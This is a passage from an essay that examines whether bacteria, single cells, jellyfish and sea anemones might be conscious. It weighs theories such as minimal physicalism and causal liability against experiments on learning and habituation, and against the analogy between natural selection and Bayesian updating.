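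Thompson has also used a more philosophical argument from Hans Jonas, who held that "life can be known only by life". On this view, physics and chemistry alone would never reveal that a bacterium is an individual with purposes. We can recognise it as one because we know from our own experience what it is to be alive, which includes having feelings. We are therefore justified in attributing feeling to everything we recognise as living. But the ability we use to recognise something needn't belong to the thing we recognise. For example, needing eyesight to appreciate a painting doesn't show that the painting can see. Thompson accepts that the argument doesn't answer scientific questions, such as whether a bacterium's sensing feels good or bad.

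Thompson finds both the case for sentience in all life and the case for restricting it to animals inconclusive. We need a reliable theory of sentience to find out which organisms are sentient, but we need to know which organisms are sentient to test a theory. This circle seems unavoidable to Thompson, who thinks people on each side end up relying on how things seem to them. Godfrey-Smith wrote in 2020 that when he looks at what bacteria do, feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson watched films of microbes with the biologist Lynn Margulis, who believed that every cell is conscious, and he has no difficulty seeing feeling in microbes.

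Some scientists argue that bacteria needn't be conscious because people do similar things unconsciously, such as adjusting their grip on a cup. Thompson objects that people are conscious, and that their unnoticed movements may depend on this. This is a good objection, and it weakens the comparison. But the example still shows that sensing and acting aren't always accompanied by feeling.

### Minimal physicalism

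Fields and colleagues' theory, minimal physicalism, describes any interaction between two physical systems as an exchange of information. It assumes that the systems have limited energy, and so can exchange only a limited amount of information at a time, and that they aren't entangled. If they were entangled, quantum physics says that neither would have a state of its own. Each exchange then amounts to a set of yes-or-no questions, and every answer takes energy. Three questions have eight possible sets of answers, and N questions have 2ᴺ. For a cell, the questions and answers pass across its membrane.

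This applies to any two systems, from molecules to ecosystems. Fields and colleagues use it to explain features of minds such as memory and attention, which require energy in any organism. They define consciousness as the capacity for any experience, however basic, so they aren't just using the word as another name for information processing. But they set aside why, or even whether, a system has experience in some deeper philosophical sense, and ask instead what it is aware of and how this affects what it does.

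The claim about bacteria therefore comes mostly from biology. Fields and colleagues say that neurons and brains introduced no fundamentally new molecular or electrical mechanisms, and that there is no evident point in the history of life before which organisms clearly lacked all experience. They also find similarities between cells and the systems that leading theories of consciousness describe. Networks inside cells broadcast signals widely, somewhat as the brain does in global workspace theory, and their feedback loops give them a positive Φ, which is enough for some consciousness under integrated information theory. Reber and colleagues, however, reject integrated information theory as it stands, partly because they think it implies that a beaker of shaken sand is conscious.

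Fields and colleagues are more cautious than Reber. They say that these likenesses "motivate a hypothesis" that consciousness and cognition characterise all living systems, which seems about right given the evidence. Even if no sharp boundary separates conscious from non-conscious systems, some living systems could still be non-conscious, just as midnight is dark even though there is no exact moment when day turns into night. Shared mechanisms don't settle the question either, because what matters may be how the parts are arranged. A pocket calculator and a chess computer both use transistors, but only the chess computer can play chess.

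The physics is too general to settle the question. It describes a bacterium in a sugar gradient and two molecules bumping into each other in the same terms. If exchanging information in this way were enough for experience, the molecules would have it too. If it isn't enough, we need another criterion for which systems have experience, and the formalism doesn't include one.

### Causal liability

Khadangi's (2026) theory comes closest to the claim that the three abilities are enough, though the paper, *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, is mostly about AI. Khadangi proposes that a subject of experience is a process that has to live with the results of what it does. The process must meet four conditions. It must continue through an unbroken physical chain, so that each state actually comes from the one before. It must itself settle between alternatives, even if something outside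 prompts it. The outcome must change the conditions under which it settles between alternatives again. And those consequences must stay with that process, in the sense that a copy could have the same information but not the same history.

Khadangi claims that these conditions pick out which physical process could be the one having experiences, if anything is. Much more cautiously, Khadangi conjectures that meeting them is both necessary and sufficient for minimal consciousness. Khadangi's experiments, on language models, test only the first claim, and Khadangi says they provide no evidence that the models are conscious.

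Khadangi doesn't say whether any bacterium meets the conditions, but *E. coli* seems to. Events inside the cell determine when it tumbles. The tumble takes it into different water, which changes its methylation level and perhaps its energy supply, and both affect when it tumbles next. Its memory lasts only a few seconds, but Khadangi allows short-lived changes to count. If a bacterium meets all four conditions, the conjecture implies that it has a correspondingly minimal form of experience.

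Khadangi accepts this and refuses to add a complexity threshold to exclude simple organisms without independent evidence for one. I think this is right, because if we add an exception whenever a theory has an implication we dislike, we can never learn that the theory is wrong. But then implications we are confident are false must count against it. Khadangi excludes the ordinary thermostat because replacing it with another one doesn't interrupt any history that matters to how it works. The schematic swimmer is harder to exclude, because each turn changes its next reading and its remaining energy, which determine its next turn. Anyone who is confident that two stored numbers and a rule can't feel anything has a reason to reject the conjecture. The swimmer provides a stronger reason than the bacterium does, because we know exactly what is in it.

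Khadangi discusses the main objection, that a system could meet all four conditions and feel nothing. Khadangi replies that experience always belongs to one particular subject, and that the four conditions explain what makes a process one particular subject with its own future. They may, but explaining who would have an experience, if there were one, doesn't show that there is one. Thompson found much the same gap between responding to value and feeling it.

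Both Khadangi's conjecture and CBC also allow for many subjects in a single body. Khadangi would count separate processes within an organism as separate subjects if each could meet the conditions after we cut the connections between them. Reber and colleagues say that each of our trillions of cells is conscious and that our own minds are built from them. To explain how so many small experiences could add up to one large one, Reber and Baluška liken the cells' contribution to implicit learning, which shapes our conscious lives without our noticing it. Thompson is reminded of Leibniz, who thought that we hear the roar of the sea because we perceive every wave, though we can't pick out any single one. But the waves make one sound in one listener, so the comparison doesn't explain how many separate subjects could become one.

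### Moral concern for microbes

If bacteria have experiences that feel good or bad, the moral consequences could be enormous. Reducing Suffering notes that microbes make up most of the living matter that feeds on other organic matter, and cites an estimate that they carry out 80 to 90 percent of the metabolism in soil. The Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells. Suppose there were a one-in-a-million chance that they have feelings, and that each one's feelings mattered a billionth as much as a person's. Their expected moral weight would then equal that of 10¹⁵ people, more than a hundred thousand times the human population. That probability and weighting are invented, and people disagree about whether such tiny probabilities should guide what we do. We also wouldn't know how to act on the result, because we don't know whether a bacterium's life would be pleasant or unpleasant on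 balance, whether it is bad for a cell to burst or good for it to divide, or whether a course of antibiotics would cause great suffering or end it. And if bacterial experience has no good or bad in it, those who ground moral concern in valence would have no reason to worry about it.

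## Learning without a brain: single cells and jellyfish

Reber and colleagues claim that single cells can learn associations, which matters to anyone who thinks a creature has to learn in order to have experience. *E. coli*'s swimming is weak evidence for this claim, because past chemical concentrations affect it only briefly. Better evidence of learning in simple organisms comes from much larger single cells that live in ponds, and from sea animals that have nerve cells but no brain.

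### What an experiment has to rule out

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, start by defining learning as any lasting, adaptive change in behaviour that depends on the organism's experience. They point out that this definition is too broad, because animals also behave differently once they have matured or become hungry. Researchers therefore usually add a requirement about what happens inside the organism. Some require that it form an association between two things, others that it extract information from its experience and store it for later use. Nobody can watch either process directly in a living cell, so experimenters mostly work by ruling out other explanations.

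Suppose a cell contracts when someone taps its dish, but stops contracting after thirty taps. It may just be worn out. The usual check is to tap harder, because an exhausted cell wouldn't contract then either.

The sensor may also have adjusted, as eyes do in a dark room. The methylation system in *E. coli* makes this kind of adjustment, and so does the single-celled *Paramecium* when its surroundings warm up. When *Paramecium* cells are moved from 25 °C to 30 °C, their swimming returns to normal over a couple of hours and they come to prefer 30 °C. In *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* (2021), Brette classes this as adaptation and reserves the term "learning" for persistent changes that are specific to a stimulus.

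Electric shocks can cause sensitisation, a general rise in responsiveness. An organism that has just had several shocks may flinch at anything, including a light. If the experimenter has been pairing the light with the shocks, the flinch looks like a learned association. Experimenters can control for this with a second group that gets the same lights and shocks at unrelated times. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* describes an early study in which *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracted in response to light after training with light and shock together. The experimenter hadn't tested cells that received only the shocks, so the result could have been sensitisation.

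Training can also change the water that small aquatic creatures live in. Food or waste left behind may keep affecting the cells after the training ends. The cells would then be responding to their current surroundings, not to a memory of the training stored inside them.

### Gelber's wire

*Paramecium* is a single-celled organism about a tenth of a millimetre long that eats bacteria. In 1952 Beatrice Gelber reported an attempt to train it with food. She lowered a wire into a culture of *Paramecium aurelia* for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third training trial she coated the wire with bacteria first. After training, she lowered a clean wire and counted the cells clinging to it. More cells clung than before training, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment, cells that had met only a clean wire showed no such change, so familiarity with the wire alone did not explain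 the result.

Gelber went on to find several parallels with animal learning. The cells still responded three hours later if she had spaced out the training trials, but not if she had crowded them together. Spacing also helps bees and people learn. In later work the effect lasted up to 12 hours, which is a long time for a creature that reproduces so quickly. Trained cells didn't approach the wire in the dark, which suggested that they found it by light.

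The psychologist Donald Jensen thought leftover bacteria explained the whole effect. Samples he took from near the wire after training were full of bacteria, which could have drawn the cells there or made them more likely to stick to surfaces. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the slide between trials, and that after training, a wire with food drew a larger response than food alone. She also noted that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Jensen replied that her stirring wasn't enough to disperse them.

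In 1958, Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment and got her result. But when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, the cells no longer gathered at the wire. They concluded that bacteria near the wire had been attracting the cells.

Gershman and colleagues propose another reading, based on an effect psychologists call contingency degradation. In animal conditioning, a tone that comes before a shock loses its effect if shocks come just as often without the tone, even if the number of pairings stays the same. On this reading, the cells stopped responding to the wire because the stirring spread food through the whole dish, so the wire no longer predicted where food was.

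That is possible, but one stir would have to do what usually takes many trials in which a tone no longer predicts a shock. If leftover bacteria were attracting the cells, however, a single good stir should abolish the effect. The psychologist James McConnell defended Gelber more simply, saying that a well-trained rat might also refuse to run its maze after being thoroughly shaken.

Katz and Deterline also ran the entire experiment in the dark, and the cells still clung to the wire, though they could not have recognised it by light. Brette suggests that feeding makes paramecia less active and more likely to stick to surfaces, so they tend to stay at the wire where they fed. A defender of Gelber could argue that cells trained in the dark learned the feel of the wire, but that differs from her claim and would need its own experiment.

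Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning, which seems too strong. They make a good case that her critics were careless and that reviewers dismissed her too quickly, but leftover food could still explain her results. Moving trained cells into clean water before the test would distinguish the two explanations much better than stirring did.

### Tubes, lights and tones

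Other *Paramecium* experiments have had similar problems. In 1940 a researcher named French drew single cells into a thin vertical tube and timed their escape from the bottom. Escape took about 30 seconds at first and about 15 after a few trials. The improvement lasted at least two hours, and several laboratories have reproduced it. One proposed explanation was that the cells left a substance in the tube that affected later trials, but this doesn't fit an earlier finding that many cells improved to the same extent in the same tube.

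*Stentor* cells also swim downward more after repeated trials, but they do so even when the way out is at the top, and when the tube is horizontal they escape quickly from the start. Both *Paramecium* and *Stentor* normally tend to swim upward, and Brette tentatively suggests that being confined for a while suppresses this tendency, which happens to help when the exit is below. If so, the cell's past changes its behaviour, but the cell isn't learning where the exit is.

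Armus and colleagues put paramecia in a bath with a dark half and a lit half. They stimulated the cells electrically when they entered the lit half, which contained the negative electrode, and the cells later spent more time there than before. Gershman and colleagues cite this as learning. Brette points out that current drives paramecia toward the negative electrode anyway, so the procedure kept them in the light, and they may have got used to the light. The effect also fades, whereas a learned association should last.

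The best evidence that a single cell can learn an association is an experiment that Hennessey and colleagues published in 1979. Through a speaker under the slide, they played a tone that the cells initially ignored, and they gave an electric shock in the middle of it. After a few trials, the cells made their avoiding reaction, a brief reversal and turn, when the tone began, before the shock arrived. When the tone then came without shocks, the reaction disappeared, which psychologists call extinction. The cells could also learn to react to a 300-hertz tone and not to a 500-hertz one, or the reverse, and they still remembered up to 24 hours later.

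*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* argues that this experiment didn't exclude sensitisation. But Gershman and colleagues report that Hennessey's group also ran a control in which the vibration and the shock came at unrelated times, and those cells didn't learn. Sensitisation also doesn't easily explain the difference between the two tones, because a cell that had only become more reactive should react to both.

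Even so, one good experiment from 1979 is weak evidence for a claim about single cells in general, especially as other studies with shock or heat gave inconsistent results. Conditioning can be hard to reproduce even in animals with brains. McConnell himself had reported it in flatworms, but *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes repeated failures with the traditional pairing of white light and shock. The experimenters then tried ultraviolet light, partly because flatworms can sense it but have no obvious reason to have evolved a response to electric shocks.

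### Habituation in *Stentor*

The evidence for habituation in single cells is much stronger. *Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. When something disturbs it, it contracts into a ball within milliseconds and then takes about a minute to stretch out again. It can't feed while contracted, so it loses feeding time whenever it contracts at a harmless ripple. *Stentor* contracts less and less often when it is tapped gently and repeatedly.

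Fatigue doesn't explain this decline. A strong stimulus still makes a habituated cell contract, and in 1969 the biologist David Wood found that the decline depends on how many stimuli the cell has received, not on how many times it has contracted. If the contracting machinery were wearing out, the number of contractions should matter.

A related species, *Stentor roeseli*, has a more varied response. Jennings, who watched the amoeba chase its cyst, reported in 1906 that under repeated irritation this cell bends away, then reverses the beating of its cilia, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off. In 1967 two researchers failed to reproduce this because they used the wrong species, and many experts dismissed the finding. A 2019 study of *S. roeseli* confirmed Jennings's account. Trying a different response when the first one fails is more flexible than just responding less, though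 a fixed program that moves to the next step after each failure could also produce this behavior.

The most detailed study of habituation in a single cell is Ramdas and colleagues' *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026). A small motorised piston tapped the dish from below 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes. The cells then rested for one, two, three or five hours and received another 60 taps. With 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations, the experiment produced 144,000 recorded responses.

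With taps one minute apart, a typical cell's chance of contracting fell to half its starting value after about 11 taps. Nearly all cells reached this point between the 3rd tap and the 27th. The average across cells falls smoothly, but individual cells seem to change rather abruptly, at different times. When the taps were two or three minutes apart, the typical cell needed about 12 or 13, so the drop depended much more on the number of taps than on the time between them.

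After an hour's break, cells that had received a tap every minute had regained about 70 percent of their initial responsiveness. They then needed about 36 percent fewer taps to lose half of what they had regained. Researchers call this faster relearning "potentiation" and also see it in animals. It suggests that the first series of taps left a trace that outlasted the change in behaviour.

The cells might not have fully recovered before the second series, in which case they could have stopped contracting sooner even if their responses weren't fading any faster. To test this, Ramdas and colleagues compared the cells at moments when they were equally responsive. For each series, they plotted how quickly the chance of contracting was falling against how high that chance was at the time. If the cells had only started from a lower point, the second series should have followed the same curve as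 the first, with the upper part missing. The curves differed in all 12 combinations.

Simple habituation can be modelled as a leaky bucket. Each tap on the cell adds some water, and the fuller the bucket, the less likely the cell is to contract. During a rest the water drains and the cell recovers. Engineers call this model a leaky integrator, and a version with no leak describes the adaptation of *E. coli*. But if the water level is all there is, two cells with the same level must respond to the next tap in the same way. Explaining the *Stentor* results requires something like a second bucket, which fills from the first, drains more slowly and affects how much each tap adds. Without it, the cell couldn't relearn faster when starting from the same level of responsiveness.

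One of the study's reviewers had also found faster relearning in *Stentor*, but had always suspected that it might just be incomplete recovery. The new analysis persuaded this reviewer, who was still puzzled by the odd-looking second series after two-minute taps and a one-hour rest. The authors attributed this to the shape of one fitted curve and promised to discuss it. The other reviewer thought readers would need more help to follow the argument about relearning. The authors also agreed to be more tentative about how the memory fades.

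Ramdas and colleagues say that their data are too noisy for strong claims about how all the settings interact. They counted only cells that stayed anchored through both series, so the results don't cover any cells that reacted by swimming away. These limits cast little doubt on the basic finding that the cells habituate. In *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, Marshall also explains *Stentor*'s behaviour with processes that run at different speeds, and has been testing the model with mixed sequences of strong and weak stimuli.

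### What the memory is made of

In animals, lasting memories usually depend on making new proteins, and drugs that block protein production tend to impair those memories. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) treated cells with two such drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin, and found that the cells habituated faster than usual.

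*Stentor* therefore doesn't seem to need new proteins to habituate. In *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, Gadye suggests that the cell may store the memory by attaching chemical tags to proteins it already has, and that blocking protein production may free energy and materials for this. The study points to calcium and to CaMKII, an enzyme that responds to calcium by attaching phosphate to other proteins. Earlier work by Wood suggested that habituation changes the channels through which the cell detects touch, so the tags may act there.

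UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) compares this machinery to that of neurons in the human brain, and suggests that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. Neurons also use CaMKII to store memories, but the drugs had the opposite effect to the one they have in animals, so the whole process can't be the same. As with the ancient mechanisms that Fields and colleagues point to, having similar machinery doesn't show that feeling is shared.

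### Weak taps before strong ones

Habituation involves only one stimulus. In 2026 Samuel Gershman's group at Harvard posted a preprint on whether *Stentor* can also associate two. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave cells a weak tap, which made only a few of them contract, and a strong tap one second later. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, roughly the time a cell needs to stretch out again. After about ten pairs, the cells were contracting at the weak tap. This response gradually faded with further pairs.

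We would expect the early rise if a weak tap had come to act as a warning. The later fall could be ordinary habituation, in which the cells stop reacting to a harmless sequence. Gershman thinks the result suggests that individual cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms". The result surprised him because there had been no earlier evidence of associative learning in this species.

Sensitisation would also produce a rise followed by a fall. Ten strong taps might make a cell readier to contract at any touch, until habituation took over. Repeated strong stimuli keep *Stentor* from habituating. Giving another group the same weak and strong taps at unrelated times would test for this, but Refractor's account doesn't describe such a group. If those cells became just as ready to contract at weak taps, the pairing would have had no effect.

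This control is especially important because a weak tap and a strong tap are the same kind of event, and the cell presumably detects both through the same channels. Any general change in those channels would alter the response to weak taps. Pavlov's bell, by contrast, had nothing to do with food until he paired them. Pairing a strong tap with a different kind of signal, such as a change of light, would be more convincing. So would tests like Hennessey's, in which *Paramecium* learned to react to one signal and ignore a similar one.

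More broadly, these tests may not suit cells at all. Matthew Sims and Patrick McGivern, organisers of a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, write on McGivernLab's *Events* page that it remains unresolved whether methods developed for large animals carry over straightforwardly to microorganisms. A cell might fail a test because the chosen signal is irrelevant to its life, or pass because something simpler produced the expected behaviour.

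### Box jellyfish in a striped tank

Jellyfish, like sea anemones and corals, are cnidarians, and they have nerve cells. In the Caribbean box jellyfish, these cells form a diffuse net, a ring nerve around the bell, and four clusters, called rhopalia, that hang from the bell's sides. *Setting the Pace* describes the rhopalia as integrative centres, one for each quarter of the body.

Each rhopalium of a box jellyfish has six eyes. According to *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish*, two have lenses, one pointing up and the other obliquely down, and the other four are simple pits and slits. The University of Copenhagen reports that four of the animal's eyes look up through the water's surface, letting it navigate by the mangrove canopy. The jellyfish uses the lower lens eyes to detect roots.

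A jellyfish judges how far away a root is by its contrast, or how dark it looks against the water. In clear water only distant roots look faint, but in murky water even a very close root can. Rain, algae and waves change the murkiness from day to day, so a fixed rule about contrast would often be wrong, and the jellyfish can benefit from learning.

In the experiment by Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues, 12 jellyfish swam in a round tank with grey and white stripes on its wall. The grey stripes looked like distant roots, and at first the animals bumped into the wall. Over about seven minutes, their average distance from the wall rose from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres and collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute, according to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t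 Even Require a Brain* adds that three to five bumps were enough for the jellyfish to learn.

In another tank, with black and white stripes, jellyfish avoided the wall from the beginning and didn't change, so seeing stripes for several minutes doesn't by itself make them keep their distance. Jellyfish in a plain grey tank kept bumping into the wall throughout, so bumping into it doesn't help them avoid it unless there is something to see.

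These comparisons don't rule out sensitisation. Bumping into things might make a jellyfish readier to swerve away from anything it sees, however faint. In the plain tank there was nothing to swerve from, so a sensitised jellyfish would have bumped into the wall there too. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, who wasn't involved, is also cautious, because the study used few animals and they varied a lot. Two other outside scientists wanted more of the usual tests. Catharine Rankin asked whether the jellyfish would stop avoiding the stripes if they no longer bumped into anything, and Christie Sahley asked how long they would remember.

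### The learning rhopalium

The researchers then cut rhopalia off jellyfish and placed them in front of a screen showing light grey bars, which at first had little effect. An electrode gave each rhopalium a weak pulse to imitate a bump. After training, the rhopalia responded to the bars with the nerve signals that normally accompany a swerve. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that five training sessions were enough, and that the rhopalia became no more responsive than normal when the bars and pulses weren't paired.

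That last comparison is better evidence against sensitisation than the tank experiments were, because the pulses alone didn't raise the response. It also shows that a single cluster of nerve cells can learn with no body attached. It remains unclear how the four clusters in a whole animal share what they learn. The neurobiologist Gaëlle Botton-Amiot asks whether a jellyfish that lost one cluster would forget what that cluster had seen.

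The finding that a detached rhopalium can learn is the most important result in this literature for the question of consciousness. If associative learning were enough for experience, the severed organ would be conscious. An intact jellyfish might then contain four conscious subjects, or one that could be divided into four. Someone could accept this, as Khadangi does for similar cases, but most people would sooner conclude that a piece of nervous tissue can learn without feeling anything. We can't prove that the tissue feels nothing, but anyone who is sure of this can't treat the same kind of learning in the whole animal as proof of experience.

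### Sea anemones

The clearest demonstration of conditioning in an animal without a brain involves the starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*, which has no eyes but responds to light. Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, paired a light with a mild electric shock in 20 rounds over 50 minutes. The shock makes the animal pull in its mouth end and tentacles. Ten minutes after training, they turned on the light alone for a minute and counted how many animals retracted, without knowing which group each recording came from.

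| Group (36 animals each) | Retracted at the light |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at separate times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

The group that received only shocks served as the control for sensitisation, and it reacted to the light less often than untrained animals did. Animals that received both stimuli at separate times reacted somewhat more often, but less than half as often as those that received them together. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 84 paired and 82 unpaired animals, using software that tracked each animal's body length. By this measure, which missed slight retractions, 49 percent of the paired animals and 24 percent of the unpaired animals retracted.

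This is better evidence than any of the single-cell experiments on association, because the groups differ in the way they should if the pairing matters. However, the test came only ten minutes after training, so it doesn't show whether the memory lasts for hours. The researchers also gave the light and the shock at the same time, and giving the light first would better test whether the animal can use it as a warning. Before this study, the only evidence for classical conditioning in sea anemones was two much older experiments that nobody had replicated.

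Jellyfish and anemones are only distantly related within the cnidarians, so if both can learn associations, their common ancestor may have been able to as well. The ability could go back further, to the ancestor that cnidarians share with nearly all other animals, or it may have evolved more than once. Nagayasu Nakanishi, an evolutionary biologist, notes that similar mechanisms in jellyfish and other animals would suggest a shared origin, while very different ones would suggest separate origins. Ginsburg and Jablonka argued in 2010 that experience began with associative learning. If they are right, how old experience is and whether it arose only once depend on when and how often this kind of learning evolved.

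### If learning were enough

Habituation clearly occurs in *Stentor*, and associative learning very probably occurs in anemones and jellyfish. One good experiment supports associative learning in *Paramecium*, while the evidence for it in *Stentor* depends on a control for sensitisation. A criterion for consciousness that requires only learning therefore doesn't distinguish animals with brains from organisms without them, and if habituation counts as learning, it doesn't even distinguish animals from single cells.

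Cells in a laboratory flask may also habituate. Gershman and colleagues cite the biochemist Daniel Koshland's work on PC12 cells, a mammalian line of hormone-producing cells that respond less and less to a repeated chemical signal. Non-neural human cells also respond differently to spaced and crowded training. These cells have no behaviour in the ordinary sense, but the change inside them has much the same form as *Stentor*'s. A person who thinks habituation guarantees experience would have to say either that the flask contains millions of conscious subjects or that something besides the learning matters.

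Associative learning doesn't need much machinery either. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* argues that chemical reactions inside a cell could in principle carry out any computation, so association doesn't require nerve cells. The schematic swimmer could learn an association with a light sensor, a shock sensor and one more stored number, which starts at 0. The number moves halfway toward 1 whenever a flash comes just before a shock, and halfway toward 0 whenever a flash comes with no shock after it. If the number is above 0.6, the swimmer turns away at the next flash.

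After one pairing the number is 0.5, and the swimmer's behavior doesn't change. After two it is 0.75, and the swimmer turns at the flash, before any shock arrives. Shocks alone don't change the number, so they don't make the swimmer more reactive in general, and it doesn't learn to turn if flashes and shocks come at separate times. One flash without a shock lowers the number to 0.375 and the turning stops, which is extinction. Without such a flash, the swimmer keeps its memory indefinitely. With a second number for a second signal, it could learn to react to one signal and ignore the other. It would pass every test that Hennessey's *Paramecium* passed.

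Anyone who doubted that the original swimmer felt anything has little reason to change their mind now that it stores three numbers instead of two. Something with no experience at all could plainly learn a simple association, so finding this ability in a cell or a jellyfish should raise our confidence that it is conscious only a little. Learning might still be part of what makes experience possible, in combination with other things, or it might be a sign of those other things in animals that have nervous systems.

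The objection from learning still stands, because it claims only that learning is necessary for consciousness. But it now excludes fewer organisms than it seemed to, and even its exclusion of bacteria is disputed. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports work from 2026 in which bacteria adapted to changing environments and kept memories across generations. Whether an individual cell learned anything in that case depends on whether a change that outlives the cell can count as the cell's own learning.

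## Whether natural selection counts as learning

Natural selection gave *E. coli* its responses to sugar and to its own energy supply. According to the objection from learning, no individual bacterium ever found anything out in this process, so no bacterium is conscious. The full argument has four steps:

1. A system is conscious only if it learns.
2. A system learns only if its own past changes how it responds.
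3. A bacterium's useful responses come from selection among other bacteria, and its own past hasn't changed them.
4. So the bacterium doesn't learn, and it isn't conscious.

*Epistolution* (2024), a speculative paper on theories of life, supports the second step by noting that an individual "can never experience nonsurvival". The bacteria that died couldn't learn from dying, and the survivors never experienced it. But the paper is sympathetic to Reber's view that all cells are conscious, and proposes that cells must be learning in some other way.

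A defender of bacterial consciousness can also reply that the second step is too narrow. A lineage, meaning a line of ancestors and descendants, comes to respond differently because of its past, and perhaps that is learning too.

### Selection and Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. The replicator equation is a standard model of natural selection, and it gives each type's share of the population in the next generation. In words, the two rules are:

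new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ mean likelihood

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In the replicator equation, fitness is the average number of descendants that an individual of a given type leaves. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, credits Harper and Shalizi with independently noticing in 2009 that the two rules have the same form.

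Suppose half the bacteria in a flask are type A, with fitness 1.1, and half are type B, with fitness 1.0. The mean fitness is 1.05, so after one generation A's share is 0.5 × 1.1 ÷ 1.05, or about 52.4 percent. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. A's share first passes 99 percent after 49 generations, when the ratio is about 107 to 1.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, where one lands heads 55 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 0.55 ÷ 0.50, which is also 1.1, so after 49 heads in a row the odds are about 107 to 1. The fitnesses are twice the likelihoods, but *Redefining Fitness* (2025) notes that a constant factor like this cancels out when we compare types. A tail would multiply the odds by 0.9, much as a bad season for type A would reduce its lead. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating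 with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) compares Bayesian updating to selection without new variation in a changing environment.

The ratio of type A to type B cells in the flask ends up matching the odds a perfect reasoner would reach, but no cell has changed its response to anything. Cells of each type divided into more cells of the same type.

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, argues that natural selection is inference because inference is by definition any process that involves a Bayesian update. Campbell concludes from this that inference isn't confined to human minds. But if inference doesn't need a mind, showing that selection is inference gives us no reason to think it involves one.

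The shared equation is also weak evidence of learning. Suppose someone puts equal sums in two savings accounts, one paying 10 percent a year and the other paying nothing. After 49 years the first holds about 107 times as much as the second, and its share of the total has followed the replicator equation throughout. Nobody would say the money had learned which account was better. Iacovacci points out that many systems follow this equation without inferring anything, and *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) calls the analogy with Bayes, as it stood then, "little more than a match of labels".

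The match is also exact only for an infinite population without mutation. In a real flask, the line of a single type A cell among many type B cells would die out by chance about four times out of five, if the number of offspring per cell followed a Poisson distribution. Bayes's rule has no random step that could eliminate a good hypothesis in this way.

Mutation is less of a problem for the comparison with learning than it may seem. A forecaster who suspects that the world has changed since the last observation will move some probability from the favoured hypothesis to similar ones, and *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* matches mutation to this step. Iacovacci instead treats each mutation as a natural experiment, with the mutant offspring as the treated case and its parent as the control. But the parent and the mutant just leave different numbers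 of descendants, whereas in an ordinary experiment someone compares the two results.

### Learning how to vary

In *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), Watson, Mills and colleagues make a stronger case that evolution learns, one that doesn't depend on the replicator equation. They use a common definition of learning, which is improving at a task with experience. "Experience" here means past exposure, which need not be felt. They distinguish improving a solution from improving a model of what good solutions have in common. A student who memorises last year's exam answers has some good solutions, but a student who works out the principles behind them can also answer new questions. Watson and colleagues think evolution can do something like working out the principles, because selection acts on the connections between genes as well as on single traits.

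Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, gives the example of an animal's legs. If the front and hind legs vary independently, the animal needs several changes to become taller, and it may be worse off with only some of them. But if the genes are connected so that all the legs vary together, one mutation can lengthen all four. Repeated selection for matching legs tends to strengthen such connections, which makes it easier for the lineage to evolve a new height later.

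This resembles a well-known rule for learning in neural networks, which strengthens the connection between two units when they are active at the same time. Watson concludes from computer models that gene networks evolve the way neural networks learn, and that this requires no foresight. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) suggest that the same idea could explain how ecosystems become organised and how new kinds of individual, such as multicellular animals, evolve.

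The idea makes evolution look much more like learning than the flask does, because a lineage's past affects how well it copes with conditions it has never met. But only the lineage improves, since each animal is born with legs that either vary together or don't. If learning made a system conscious, this would be a reason to think the lineage was conscious, but it wouldn't make the individual bacterium any more likely to be.

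*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) describes a process that might occur within a single cell. A network whose connections give way slightly under stress, and which is occasionally disturbed, can reorganise itself in a way equivalent to associative learning, without any selection. Networks of genes or chemical reactions may meet these conditions. If a cell's chemistry did this during the cell's lifetime, the cell itself would be learning. But ecosystems may meet them too, and very few people think that a forest feels anything.

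### Bacteria that prepare for what usually comes next

Lineages of bacteria have evolved a response that looks much like Pavlov's conditioning. When *E. coli* enters an animal's mouth, its surroundings warm up, and oxygen becomes scarce soon afterwards as it moves into the gut. In 2008, Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported that warming the bacteria from 25 °C to 37 °C made them turn down genes for using oxygen, even though oxygen was plentiful. This response is wasteful in a laboratory vessel but prepares them for the gut.

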